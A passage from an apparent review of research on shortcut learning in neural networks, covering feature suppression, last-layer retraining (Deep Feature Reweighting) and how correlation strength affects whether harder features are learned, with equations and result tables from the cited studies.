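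LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a similar competition between a shortcut and a harder feature. Their two-layer network receives new examples at every step, so it cannot memorize them. XOR determines the label exactly, and a single bit serves as the shortcut. They proved that the network ends up following the shortcut if the share of minority examples, where the shortcut disagrees with the label, shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the number of input bits *d* grows. After roughly as much data as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, the network is right on nearly all majority examples and wrong on nearly all minority examples.

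Their simulations, which used 100 input bits, had a different result when the correlation was weaker. Several units began to respond to XOR around step 500, after the network had processed about 2.5 million examples, while others continued to encode the shortcut. More data can therefore help the network represent the harder feature in some conditions but not in others. Hermann and Lampinen's network already favored the easy feature when that feature's predictivity was only 0.8, so more data might have changed their result. The setups differ, though, since their XOR feature was wrong 10% of the time.

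Hermann and Lampinen probed only the last hidden layer of the perceptron, so it is unclear whether no layer computed XOR or an earlier layer did and later ones failed to pass it on. The last layer is equally unhelpful in both cases, but in the second, retraining the layers after the one that still had the feature would be enough to recover it.

### Unequal shares of the representation

In the binary task, a network can use either of two features to predict one label. Hermann and Lampinen also trained a network to output the easy and the hard feature separately, so that it needed both. They compared networks by checking which inputs produced similar activations in each. By this measure, the network with two outputs closely resembled one trained to output only the easy feature.

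In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a perceptron on 32-bit inputs to predict two independent features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. With enough training data, the network predicted both perfectly on new examples.

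To measure how strongly a representation expresses a feature, they predicted the activations from the feature by linear regression and calculated

R² = 1 − (variance that the feature leaves unexplained) / (total variance of the activations).

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, while the hard feature explained about 5%.

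A low share of variance is not the same as low decodability. The regression behind R² runs from the feature to the activations, whereas a probe runs from the activations to the feature. Suppose a representation has three entries,

√10 · z_s, z_c and 3 · u,

where z_s is the easy feature, z_c the hard one and u something irrelevant, each independently +1 or −1. Their variances are 10, 1 and 9, so the easy feature accounts for 50% of the total and the hard one for 5%. The sign of the second entry still identifies the hard feature without error. As with the weak bird signal in the earlier example, noise in the same entry would limit decoding, but a small signal alone does not.

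A network can still use a feature that has low variance. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with each feature. Shifts along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature, and only extremely large shifts changed its answers about the easy one. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift than reversing those about the easy one, as expected if the hard feature's two values lie closer together.

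A researcher who looks only at the directions with the most variance can miss a hard feature that the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two highest-variance directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions. They might have concluded from a plot of the first two that training had suppressed the hard feature, even though the network was using it without error.

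The researchers traced the gap to two causes. The first is that networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance in the representation. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute the XOR of two bits by checking that at least one is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for 1,0 and 0,1. These methods produce different activations, so a regression on the XOR value misses some of the activity involved in computing the feature. The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted all the activity related to its input bits.

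The pattern has exceptions. In networks without residual connections, which let activations skip layers, color accounted for the largest share of variance on images similar to Trifeature. In ResNets, which have these connections, shape accounted for the largest share, even though they also learned color first. Shape no longer had the largest share in ResNets when there were fewer possible answers and more objects in the picture.

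Variance can still affect what happens when someone reuses a representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of frozen networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature, using a new label that the two features predicted equally well. When both were weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them about equally, but when both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. This is probably because a feature with a large signal needs only a small weight to change the score, so the classifier learns to use it sooner. Even when a hard feature is perfectly decodable, a new last layer can therefore still rely mostly on the easy one if its training data contain the shortcut.

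### Suppression without a label classifier

In ordinary training, a classifier sits on top of the representation and may be what ignores the core feature. *Contrastive learning* trains a feature extractor, usually called an encoder, without one. The method takes two randomly altered versions, or views, of the same image, for instance different crops with shifted colors. It rewards the encoder for giving the two views similar representations and for keeping them apart from those of other images. For views i and j of one image, the usual loss is

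−log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity between two outputs and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar images count. The loss is low when the encoder can match each view to its partner. If one easy feature is enough for that, the encoder has little reason to learn another.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) demonstrated this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* with pairs of handwritten digits on a 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 × 20 pixels, and the other ranged from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, then fitted linear probes to images containing a single digit. The table gives the probes' accuracy at a temperature of 0.2.

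| Width of the second digit | SimCLR, small digit | SimCLR, second digit | Supervised, small digit | Untrained, small digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

The small digit's decodability fell from 98.7% to 20.3% as its neighbor grew, although its own size never changed. Supervised training of the same network kept decodability at 99%, so neither the architecture nor the digit's size caused the drop. The evidence for suppression again comes from comparing two trained networks. Even in the worst case, the small digit was slightly more decodable from the trained network than from an untrained one, so training had failed to develop the feature rather than destroyed it.

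Chen and colleagues also attached a random number, encoded in a few extra channels, to each image and kept it identical in both views. A few bits of this number were enough to ruin what the encoder learned about the picture itself. Because *n* bits can distinguish up to 2ⁿ images, an encoder can match most views in a batch by the number alone. Larger batches help only slowly, because offsetting each extra bit takes a batch about twice as large.

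Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, asked whether better optimization would solve the problem. They counted a feature as suppressed if the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. This standard is much stricter than reduced decodability, because no probe could predict a suppressed feature better than chance. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, they proved that some encoders with the lowest possible loss suppress a given feature while others fully distinguish its values, so minimizing the loss alone does not determine whether an encoder represents the feature.

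A lower loss can accompany a worse representation of the harder features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on Trifeature with different settings, and those with lower loss tended to allow better decoding of color but worse decoding of shape and texture. Making the images harder to tell apart, for example by lowering the temperature, improved decoding of shape and texture but worsened decoding of color. Chen and colleagues' results on digits fit this pattern, since lowering the temperature to 0.05 raised the worst accuracy for the small digit from about 20% to 39.9%.

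Most of these experiments measure only what a linear probe can recover. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) defines a feature as suppressed if no linear readout of the representation reproduces it exactly. This is weaker than Robinson and colleagues' definition, since the representation may still determine the feature nonlinearly.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied why training produces one encoder rather than another with equally low loss. They analyzed a linear encoder with too few output dimensions to represent every feature. Among the solutions that minimize the loss, the one with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most across the data and drops the rest. In their simulations, gradient descent found such solutions.

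The analysis suggests that a larger representation should reduce suppression. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes. When they widened a ResNet-18 from 4 to 128 units, a probe's accuracy on the classes rose from 11.7% to 38.5%. Widening also increases the network's general capacity, so some of that gain may not come from reduced suppression. However, they proved that a feature can be lost no matter how large the representation is if the random alterations disturb it while leaving a rich set of irrelevant features intact.

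The size of the representation may also have affected the AlexNet results, because Hermann and Lampinen narrowed the fully connected layers to 29 units for Trifeature. They note that the effect of this width has yet to be studied. The narrow layers cannot fully explain the suppression, because it also occurred in ResNet-50.

Xue and colleagues also observed training weaken features that a network had already learned. They used a supervised form of contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of all images with the same label. The labels divided CIFAR-100 into 20 broad categories, and the researchers used linear probes to test whether the network also distinguished the 100 finer classes within them. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data, reaching around 80% for some classes, and then declined to a low level, while accuracy on the broad categories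 did not fall. The XOR feature and the small digit, by contrast, never developed properly in the networks that suppressed them.

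## Evidence that the last layer ignores features the network has learned

On several widely used benchmarks, researchers can correct most of a network's extra errors on minority groups by replacing only the last layer. This suggests that the network had learned the features it needed for those groups, but its original last layer ignored them. A new last layer could not have repaired the perceptron that failed to learn XOR, because that network had not learned the features it needed.

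### Separate contributions from bird and background

The grey-background test described earlier was a first sign that the last layer ignores features the network has learned. In that test, an ERM network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the same grey images. The skewed training data had therefore lowered the first network's accuracy on neutral backgrounds by only about one percentage point.

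The result was similar when they reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on complete images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. A network can therefore give too much weight to a small object as well as to a large background.

The grey backgrounds helped because, as noted earlier, the scores for the bird and the background add up. Kirichenko and colleagues call this *logit additivity*, after the *logits*, the class scores that enter the softmax:

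logit(complete image) ≈ logit(bird alone) + logit.

Removing the background leaves roughly the bird's term, which usually has the right sign. If the network had responded to gulls only when it also detected water, removing the forest behind a gull would not have helped.

Additivity makes it plausible that different weights would correct the error, but does not prove it. If the representation h were the sum of a bird part and a background part, the logits would add up for any weights w, because w · (h_bird + h_background) = w · h_bird + w · h_background. But the two contributions could add up for the network's current weights and still interact for other weights. The direct test is to fit a new last layer and measure its accuracy.

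### Deep Feature Reweighting step by step

On Waterbirds, Deep Feature Reweighting works as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the skewed training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, discard the last layer and compute the representation of every image in a held-out validation set.
3. Balance the groups by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so the balanced sample has 4 × 133 = 532.
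4. Standardize each of the 2,048 entries of the representation, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. With labels y_i of +1 or −1 and standardized representations z_i, this means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimize

   Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i (w · z_i + b))) + λ Σ_j |w_j|.

6. Repeat the random draw and the fit ten times, and average the ten sets of weights.

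The only setting to tune is λ, the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the classifier on half of the validation set, chose the λ that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

The penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero. This matters because there are about four times as many entries as images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

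Averaging helps because each balanced sample leaves out most of the images from the larger groups. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, a single fit reached about 85% accuracy in the worst group, while the average of three reached 88.6%. Since the classifiers are linear, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores.

### Results on four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested three datasets that, unlike Waterbirds, were not made by combining cut-out pictures. In CelebA, the task is to detect blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because blond men make up only 1% of the training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the shortcut because they often appear in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online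 comments, and the shortcut is any mention of a group identity, such as a religion or gender. The researchers used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

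Accuracy on the worst group rises by between 8.8 points, on MultiNLI, and 41.4 points, on CelebA. Average accuracy falls by up to 4.9 points. Some loss is expected because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the whole network on the worst group's loss, scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the four datasets. DFR scored about the same on three of them and three points lower on MultiNLI. DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, but it also trains on that set, while group DRO uses it only to choose settings.

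Varying ERM's settings gives more direct evidence that the last layer is at fault. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of learning rate, regularization, batch size and image augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The network that scored 24.1% reached 88.0%. The networks differed greatly in how accurately they classified minority images, but much less in how well a linear classifier could decode the bird from their features.

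### Extractors that never saw a minority example

In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed minority groups from the data used to train the extractor. They then fitted the last layer on a balanced sample of the training set that included the withheld examples.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM without minority groups | Worst group after new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
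| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% |

The Waterbirds result is surprising because the background predicted the label perfectly in the remaining data, so the network could have classified every example there without using the bird. The bird was still decodable, but the network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of that feature. The CelebA test was less demanding because it excluded only blond men, so the network still had to distinguish blond women from other women.

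On CelebA, withholding the blond men from the extractor's training even helped. When the extractor had trained on the same blond men later used to fit the new last layer, worst-group accuracy was only 80.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that an extractor produces different features for minority examples it trained on than for new ones, so a last layer fitted to the familiar examples faces a distribution shift at test time. Their plots of Waterbirds activations show such a shift, which is consistent with the earlier observation that ERM can classify every minority training image correctly and still fail on new ones. On Waterbirds, however, withholding the minority groups made almost no difference to the final accuracy (89.9%, compared with 90.2%).

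### The role of balanced data

In 2025, Hill and colleagues repeated last-layer retraining on the same four datasets to find out why it works. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the data used to train the whole network and in the held-out data used to train the new last layer. They kept the total amount of data in each stage constant.

Retraining the last layer clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. It brought no significant gain when the held-out data were equally skewed, and it tended to reduce performance on the worst group when they were more skewed.

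Hill and colleagues first suspected another cause, neural collapse, in which the representations of all training images in a class shrink toward a single point. Majority examples would largely determine that point, and held-out images would not collapse in the same way. The researchers found no strong evidence of this collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

When Hill and colleagues fitted a new last layer at a given group ratio, its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. An extractor trained on skewed data thus supported nearly as good a classifier as one trained on balanced data. This is what we would expect if the last layer ignored the harder features but training had not suppressed them much. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups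 approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that the best mixture for that dataset contains more majority than minority examples.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a new last layer could also make a network trained on ImageNet rely less on backgrounds and textures. Such a network can use many cues at once, whereas benchmarks such as Waterbirds have one known shortcut.

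To test the effect of backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet and fitted a last layer for the nine classes on ordinary photographs. The resulting network classified about 92% of objects correctly on a black background but only 86% on randomly chosen backgrounds. The frozen layers could evidently represent many of the objects that the last layer misclassified when the background was misleading.

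They then fitted another last layer on images of objects with random backgrounds. The new classifier was more accurate than the first when the background was random, black or a painting, and slightly less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue. When they changed the background of a test image, the first classifier kept its answer 87.5% of the time and the new one 92.4%.

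For textures, they used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and measured *shape bias*, the share of decisions that follow the shape. They fitted the new last layers on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which an image-processing method replaces the original textures.

| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
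| Same extractor, last layer fitted on stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Same extractor, last layer fitted on both sets | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network trained on both sets | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network trained on stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

When both sets of images were available, retraining the last layer did almost as well as training the whole network. But when only stylized images were available, retraining the last layer raised shape bias by 12.6 points, while training a new network raised it by 60. A shortage of data cannot explain the gap, since the last layer was trained on 1.2 million images.

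The remaining 47 points suggest that an extractor trained on ordinary photographs limits how far a new last layer can shift decisions toward shape. But they do not measure how much shape information the extractor lacks, because shape bias also depends on how well a network represents texture. A network trained only on stylized images may represent shape better, texture worse, or both.

Kirichenko and colleagues also point to a network that others had trained on both sets of images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet alone. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's, but it was more accurate on ordinary, corrupted and artistic images and transferred better to outlining objects. They infer that it had learned better shape features but that its last layer still favored texture. This evidence is indirect because fine-tuning changed the feature extractor as well as the last layer.

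### What group DRO improves

Group DRO changes every layer of the network, so its advantage over ERM could come from better features or from a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR, which gives a network a new last layer, to networks trained with each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before DFR was 90.6% for group DRO and 68.8% for ERM. Afterward it was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ERM, which suggests that ERM's features were already adequate.

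| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |

The ERM figures differ from those of Kirichenko and colleagues because the training settings differ, so each result should be compared with its own baseline. The CivilComments figures are not comparable at all, since Izmailov and colleagues merged the identities into one category and so had fewer groups. FMOW consists of satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, grouped by world region. Its held-out and test images are more recent than its training images, so a new last layer also adapts the network to later years.

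When both networks received last layers fitted in the same way, group DRO's advantage of 21.8 points on Waterbirds disappeared, and its advantage on CelebA shrank from 46.6 points to 1.7. If group DRO had produced a much better representation of the core feature, its advantage should have persisted. Except on FMOW, DFR also barely improved the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to the best available. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO helps mainly by weighting the features better.

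Results from longer training support this reading. The group DRO figures in the table come from *early stopping*, which keeps the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When training ran to its end, worst-group accuracy was only 68.5% on Waterbirds and 66.3% on CelebA, but DFR raised these figures to 88.2% and 90.4%. Most of the damage from long training was therefore in the last layer. With ERM, accuracy after DFR nearly peaked within five passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant. In contrast, the finer classes that Xue and colleagues studied became less decodable as training went on.

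The comparison is not exact, because DFR does not always find the best last layer. On CivilComments, it lowered group DRO's score from 80.4% to 77.3%, although the representation can support at least the 80.4% that the original last layer achieved. Judged only by the scores after DFR, ERM's features would seem better by 1.5 points. A score after DFR is a lower bound on what a linear layer could achieve, so small differences between such scores are weak evidence of which representation is better.

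DFR's high scores depend on what the extractor learned, and a network with a poor extractor still scores badly after DFR. On MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues varied weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps a network's weights small. Without weight decay, BERT reached 73.8% accuracy in the worst group after DFR. With very strong weight decay, it reached only 39.9%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

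### New domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of failure. In *domain generalization*, a network trains on several kinds of data, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then must classify a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Its errors might come from features that do not carry over to sketches, or from a last layer that weights useful features badly.

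To separate the two explanations, they trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the available domains and froze its feature extractor. They then fitted a single linear classifier on examples from all the domains, including the new one, and tested it on other examples from the new domain. They call this "cheating" because a real application would have no labelled data from that domain. As an upper reference point, they also trained a whole network on all the domains.

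The new linear classifier beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15%. It usually came close to the network trained on everything, though it was about 5 points behind on a few domains. A linear classifier can fit almost anything if the representation has enough entries, so Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the test with an extractor trained only on ImageNet. The classifier no longer performed well. Training on the other domains had therefore produced features that were useful in the new one.

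DFR's balanced Waterbirds sample contains the same four groups as the training set in different proportions, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues used examples of a kind the extractor had never seen. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the two papers share no datasets, so the papers provide largely separate evidence that ERM's features are better than its decisions suggest.

Even when good weights exist, they are not easy to find without data from the new domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a method that transforms the features of each training domain to have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations, then fits one linear classifier to all the domains together. On Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four visual styles, this raised accuracy by about 3 points over an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. On the artistic images, for example, accuracy rose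 from 61.4% to 64.7%.

They also observed that group DRO and invariant risk minimization, another robustness method, often beat ERM when all three were used to train only a linear classifier on frozen features. In earlier comparisons on DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, both had scored 5 to 10% below ERM on some domains when used to train the whole network. Like the results of Izmailov and colleagues, this suggests that such methods help mainly by producing a better linear classifier.

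### Complex features that contribute little

All these experiments start from a core feature and a shortcut that the researchers already know. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues instead collected features from a trained network and examined which ones affect its decisions. Their co-authors included Hermann and Lampinen, who had reported suppression in 2020.

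They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features from the layer that feeds the classifier. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and the method approximates each image's activation vector as a sum of these directions with non-negative coefficients. The features can outnumber the vector's 2,048 entries because the directions overlap.

To measure a feature's complexity, they asked how early in the network a linear probe could decode it. With z for the feature's value, f_ℓ(x) for the activations at layer ℓ and n for the number of layers they probed,

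complexity = 1 − (1/n) Σ_ℓ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z),

where I_V is the usable information defined earlier. Suppose that this information is 1 wherever the probe succeeds and 0 elsewhere, and that there are ten layers. A feature that is decodable from every layer then has a complexity of 0, and one that is decodable only from the last has a complexity of 0.9. Simple features included sky, grass and watermarks. Whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

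A feature's importance is the average size of its contribution to a class score. Because the last layer is linear, this contribution is the feature's value multiplied by the weight that the last layer gives to its direction. Complex features tended to be less important than simple ones at the end of training, after 90 passes through the data, but not after the first pass. This difference therefore developed during training, even though complex features were also becoming decodable, generally later than simple ones.

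This extends the Waterbirds finding to thousands of features that nobody chose in advance. The network had computed features for whiskers and insect legs that were available to its last layer, but they contributed relatively little to its decisions.

A feature can have low importance without being neglected. Whiskers may warrant a small average contribution because they appear in few photographs, and Fel and colleagues did not test whether giving complex features more weight would improve accuracy. Their measure also combines the size of a feature's activations with its weight, so a complex feature can score low because its activations are small, as in the networks where Lampinen and colleagues found that hard features explained little of the variance. Fel and colleagues took every feature from the final representation, so their method could not detect features that training had suppressed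 altogether.

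## How correlation strength and difficulty decide whether the harder feature survives

A harder feature is most at risk when an easier one predicts the label perfectly, because a network can then learn the whole task without the harder one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by joining handwritten digits from MNIST to photographs from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

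To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. They then measured how well the networks' scores still separated the two classes, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for chance. All four networks stayed at 1.00 when the photograph was replaced, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digit was replaced. Two other combinations of digits and objects gave almost the same results.

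One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone, so they were not too hard to learn. Replacing them also left the distribution of scores almost unchanged, so they seem to have had little influence even on the network's confidence. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar result with ten classes, each tied to its own digit. When the test images paired digits and photographs at random, the network's answers matched the digit about 99% of the time.

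These tests examine only outputs, so they cannot distinguish suppression from neglect. Shah and colleagues analyzed the hidden layer in one simplified problem, where the input has an easy coordinate that equals the label, a hard coordinate that is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1 for the other, and many noise coordinates. They proved that after a few steps of gradient descent, every hidden unit has a large weight on the easy coordinate, while the weights on the hard one stay close to their small initial values. The easy coordinate then almost entirely determines which units are active, and the active units only pass on weighted sums of the input. Since no weighted sum can separate 0 from both +1 and −1, a new last layer could recover the hard feature with at most about 75% accuracy. The network therefore suppresses the hard feature in this problem, which is far simpler than recognizing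 trucks.

### Three levels of difficulty

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues probed the representation of a ResNet-20 trained on the two-part images. Their Dominoes images had a 0 or a 1 on top as the shortcut and, below it, a 7 or a 9 in MNIST-MNIST, a coat or a dress in MNIST-Fashion, and a car or a truck in MNIST-CIFAR. They varied the correlation strength by making the top digit agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The network started from random weights, so pretraining could not have supplied the core feature.

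They compared the worst-group accuracy of their probes with that of a network trained and tested on images with a black top half. That network's accuracy estimates the best result to expect from the probes.

At 100% correlation, the original networks scored 0% in the worst group on all three datasets, as in the earlier experiments. At 95% and 99%, the probes almost matched the best expected accuracy on every dataset, even for cars and trucks. One conflicting image in a hundred was therefore enough for the network to learn the core feature well.

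The training loss suggests why such a small share matters. If the digit agrees with the label in a fraction *p* of the images, a classifier that uses only the digit cannot reduce its average loss below

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

This limit is 0.29 bits at 95%, 0.08 bits at 99% and zero at 100%. Below 100%, the network can reduce the loss further by learning the core feature or memorizing the exceptions, but at 100% it has almost nothing to gain from either.

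Even when the core feature survives, a new last layer may not isolate it completely. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a network on images that joined a digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the network used both halves. They replaced each half in turn and calculated the photograph's share of the total change in the output. This share was 69.9% for the ERM network, 81.6% after DFR retrained the last layer, and 95.6% for a network trained on data in which the digit was uninformative. The network averages its activations over all positions in the image before the last layer, which mixes previously separate signals from the two halves.

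### A network trained only on the digits

At 100% correlation, the probes still did well on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that networks can represent the core feature even under perfect correlation, as long as the gap in difficulty between it and the shortcut is smaller than in MNIST-CIFAR. But detectors for the strokes of a 0 or a 1 may also respond to the outline of a coat. The control described earlier shows how much accuracy such features can provide, because its network was trained only on the top halves before being given a new last layer.

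| Dataset | Core feature | Accuracy from digit-only network | Accuracy from ordinary network at 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 7 or 9 | 92.5% | About 99% |
| MNIST-Fashion | Coat or dress | 92.1% | Similar to the digit-only network |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Car or truck | 61.4% | Similar to the digit-only network |

The ordinary network clearly beat the control only on MNIST-MNIST, where it cut the error from about 8% to about 1%. It must have learned something from the bottom halves there, even though it did not need them. On MNIST-Fashion, the core feature was highly decodable from the ordinary network, and a new last layer would have used it well, but the control did about equally well without ever being trained on images of coats. On MNIST-CIFAR, the ordinary network did not learn the core feature, and what it learned from the digits did little to make that feature decodable.

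At 95% and 99% correlation, the ordinary networks beat the control on all three datasets. Transfer from the digits therefore cannot explain those results.

The MNIST-CIFAR result at 100% counts as suppression if the baseline is a network trained on the core feature alone. It does not show that training erased the core feature, because that would require a comparison with the untrained network. As with the small digit in the contrastive experiments, the feature may never have developed.

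The relevant difficulty is how hard the core feature is to learn compared with the shortcut. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes experiments that paired the same core feature with shortcuts that were easier or harder to learn. When the researchers blacked out the shortcut, accuracy stayed above 98% for the harder shortcuts but fell to about 50% for the easier ones. The low figure is hard to interpret because the network may have treated the black area as a cue, but the high one shows that the harder shortcuts did little to stop the network from learning the core feature.

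### What remains of the photograph

In a later experiment, Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained small fully connected networks on the original combination of digits, cars and trucks, with a perfectly predictive digit. The networks came from the early rounds of a method meant to make successive networks learn different features, when they still relied entirely on the digit. A linear probe on the combined middle layers of five of them distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy. Yunis thinks this figure is probably too high, because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. It is close to the 61.4% from the digit-only control, although the architectures and accuracy measures differ.

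In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) paired photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs with digits that only partly identified the class. Cars and cats always appeared with one digit, and trucks and dogs with another. The network had to use the photograph to tell vehicles from animals, but could then use the digit to tell cars from trucks.

Du then tested the network on random combinations of digits and photographs.

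| Classifier | Exact class | Vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Same network after DFR | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Network trained on photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

The original network almost always distinguished vehicles from animals, but it relied on the digit to tell the two vehicles or the two animals apart. It labelled 99% of the dogs as cats when they appeared with the digit that had accompanied cats. Training a new last layer closed about half of the gap between this network and the one trained on photographs alone. The earlier layers therefore held some information about the finer classes, though part of it may have come from features learned to separate vehicles from animals.

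This result supports the account based on training loss. The network learned nearly as much as it could about the distinction that the digit did not resolve, and much less about the distinctions that the digit already resolved.

### How many exceptions are enough

The Dominoes experiments did not test correlations between 99% and 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one value in that range with ColorMNIST, where the task is to sort digits into five classes of two digits each, and color is the shortcut. Each class has its own color, which appears on a set share of its training images. The remaining images have one of the other four colors at random. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on these images for five passes.

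| Correlation strength | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any correlation, ERM reached 94.5% accuracy. As the correlation rose from 80% to 95%, ERM's accuracy fell by 44.3 points, but DFR's fell by only 2.2. ERM's drop comes almost entirely from the last layer neglecting the digit and relying more on color, since a linear classifier can still decode the digit nearly as well.

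DFR then loses 11.2 points between 95% and 99.5%, and only 3.1 more when the last exceptions disappear, so the representation deteriorates before the correlation becomes perfect. At 99.5%, about 270 of the roughly 54,000 training images are exceptions, spread over 20 combinations of class and color with 13 or 14 images in each. With so few examples and only five passes, the network may have had too little opportunity to learn from them.

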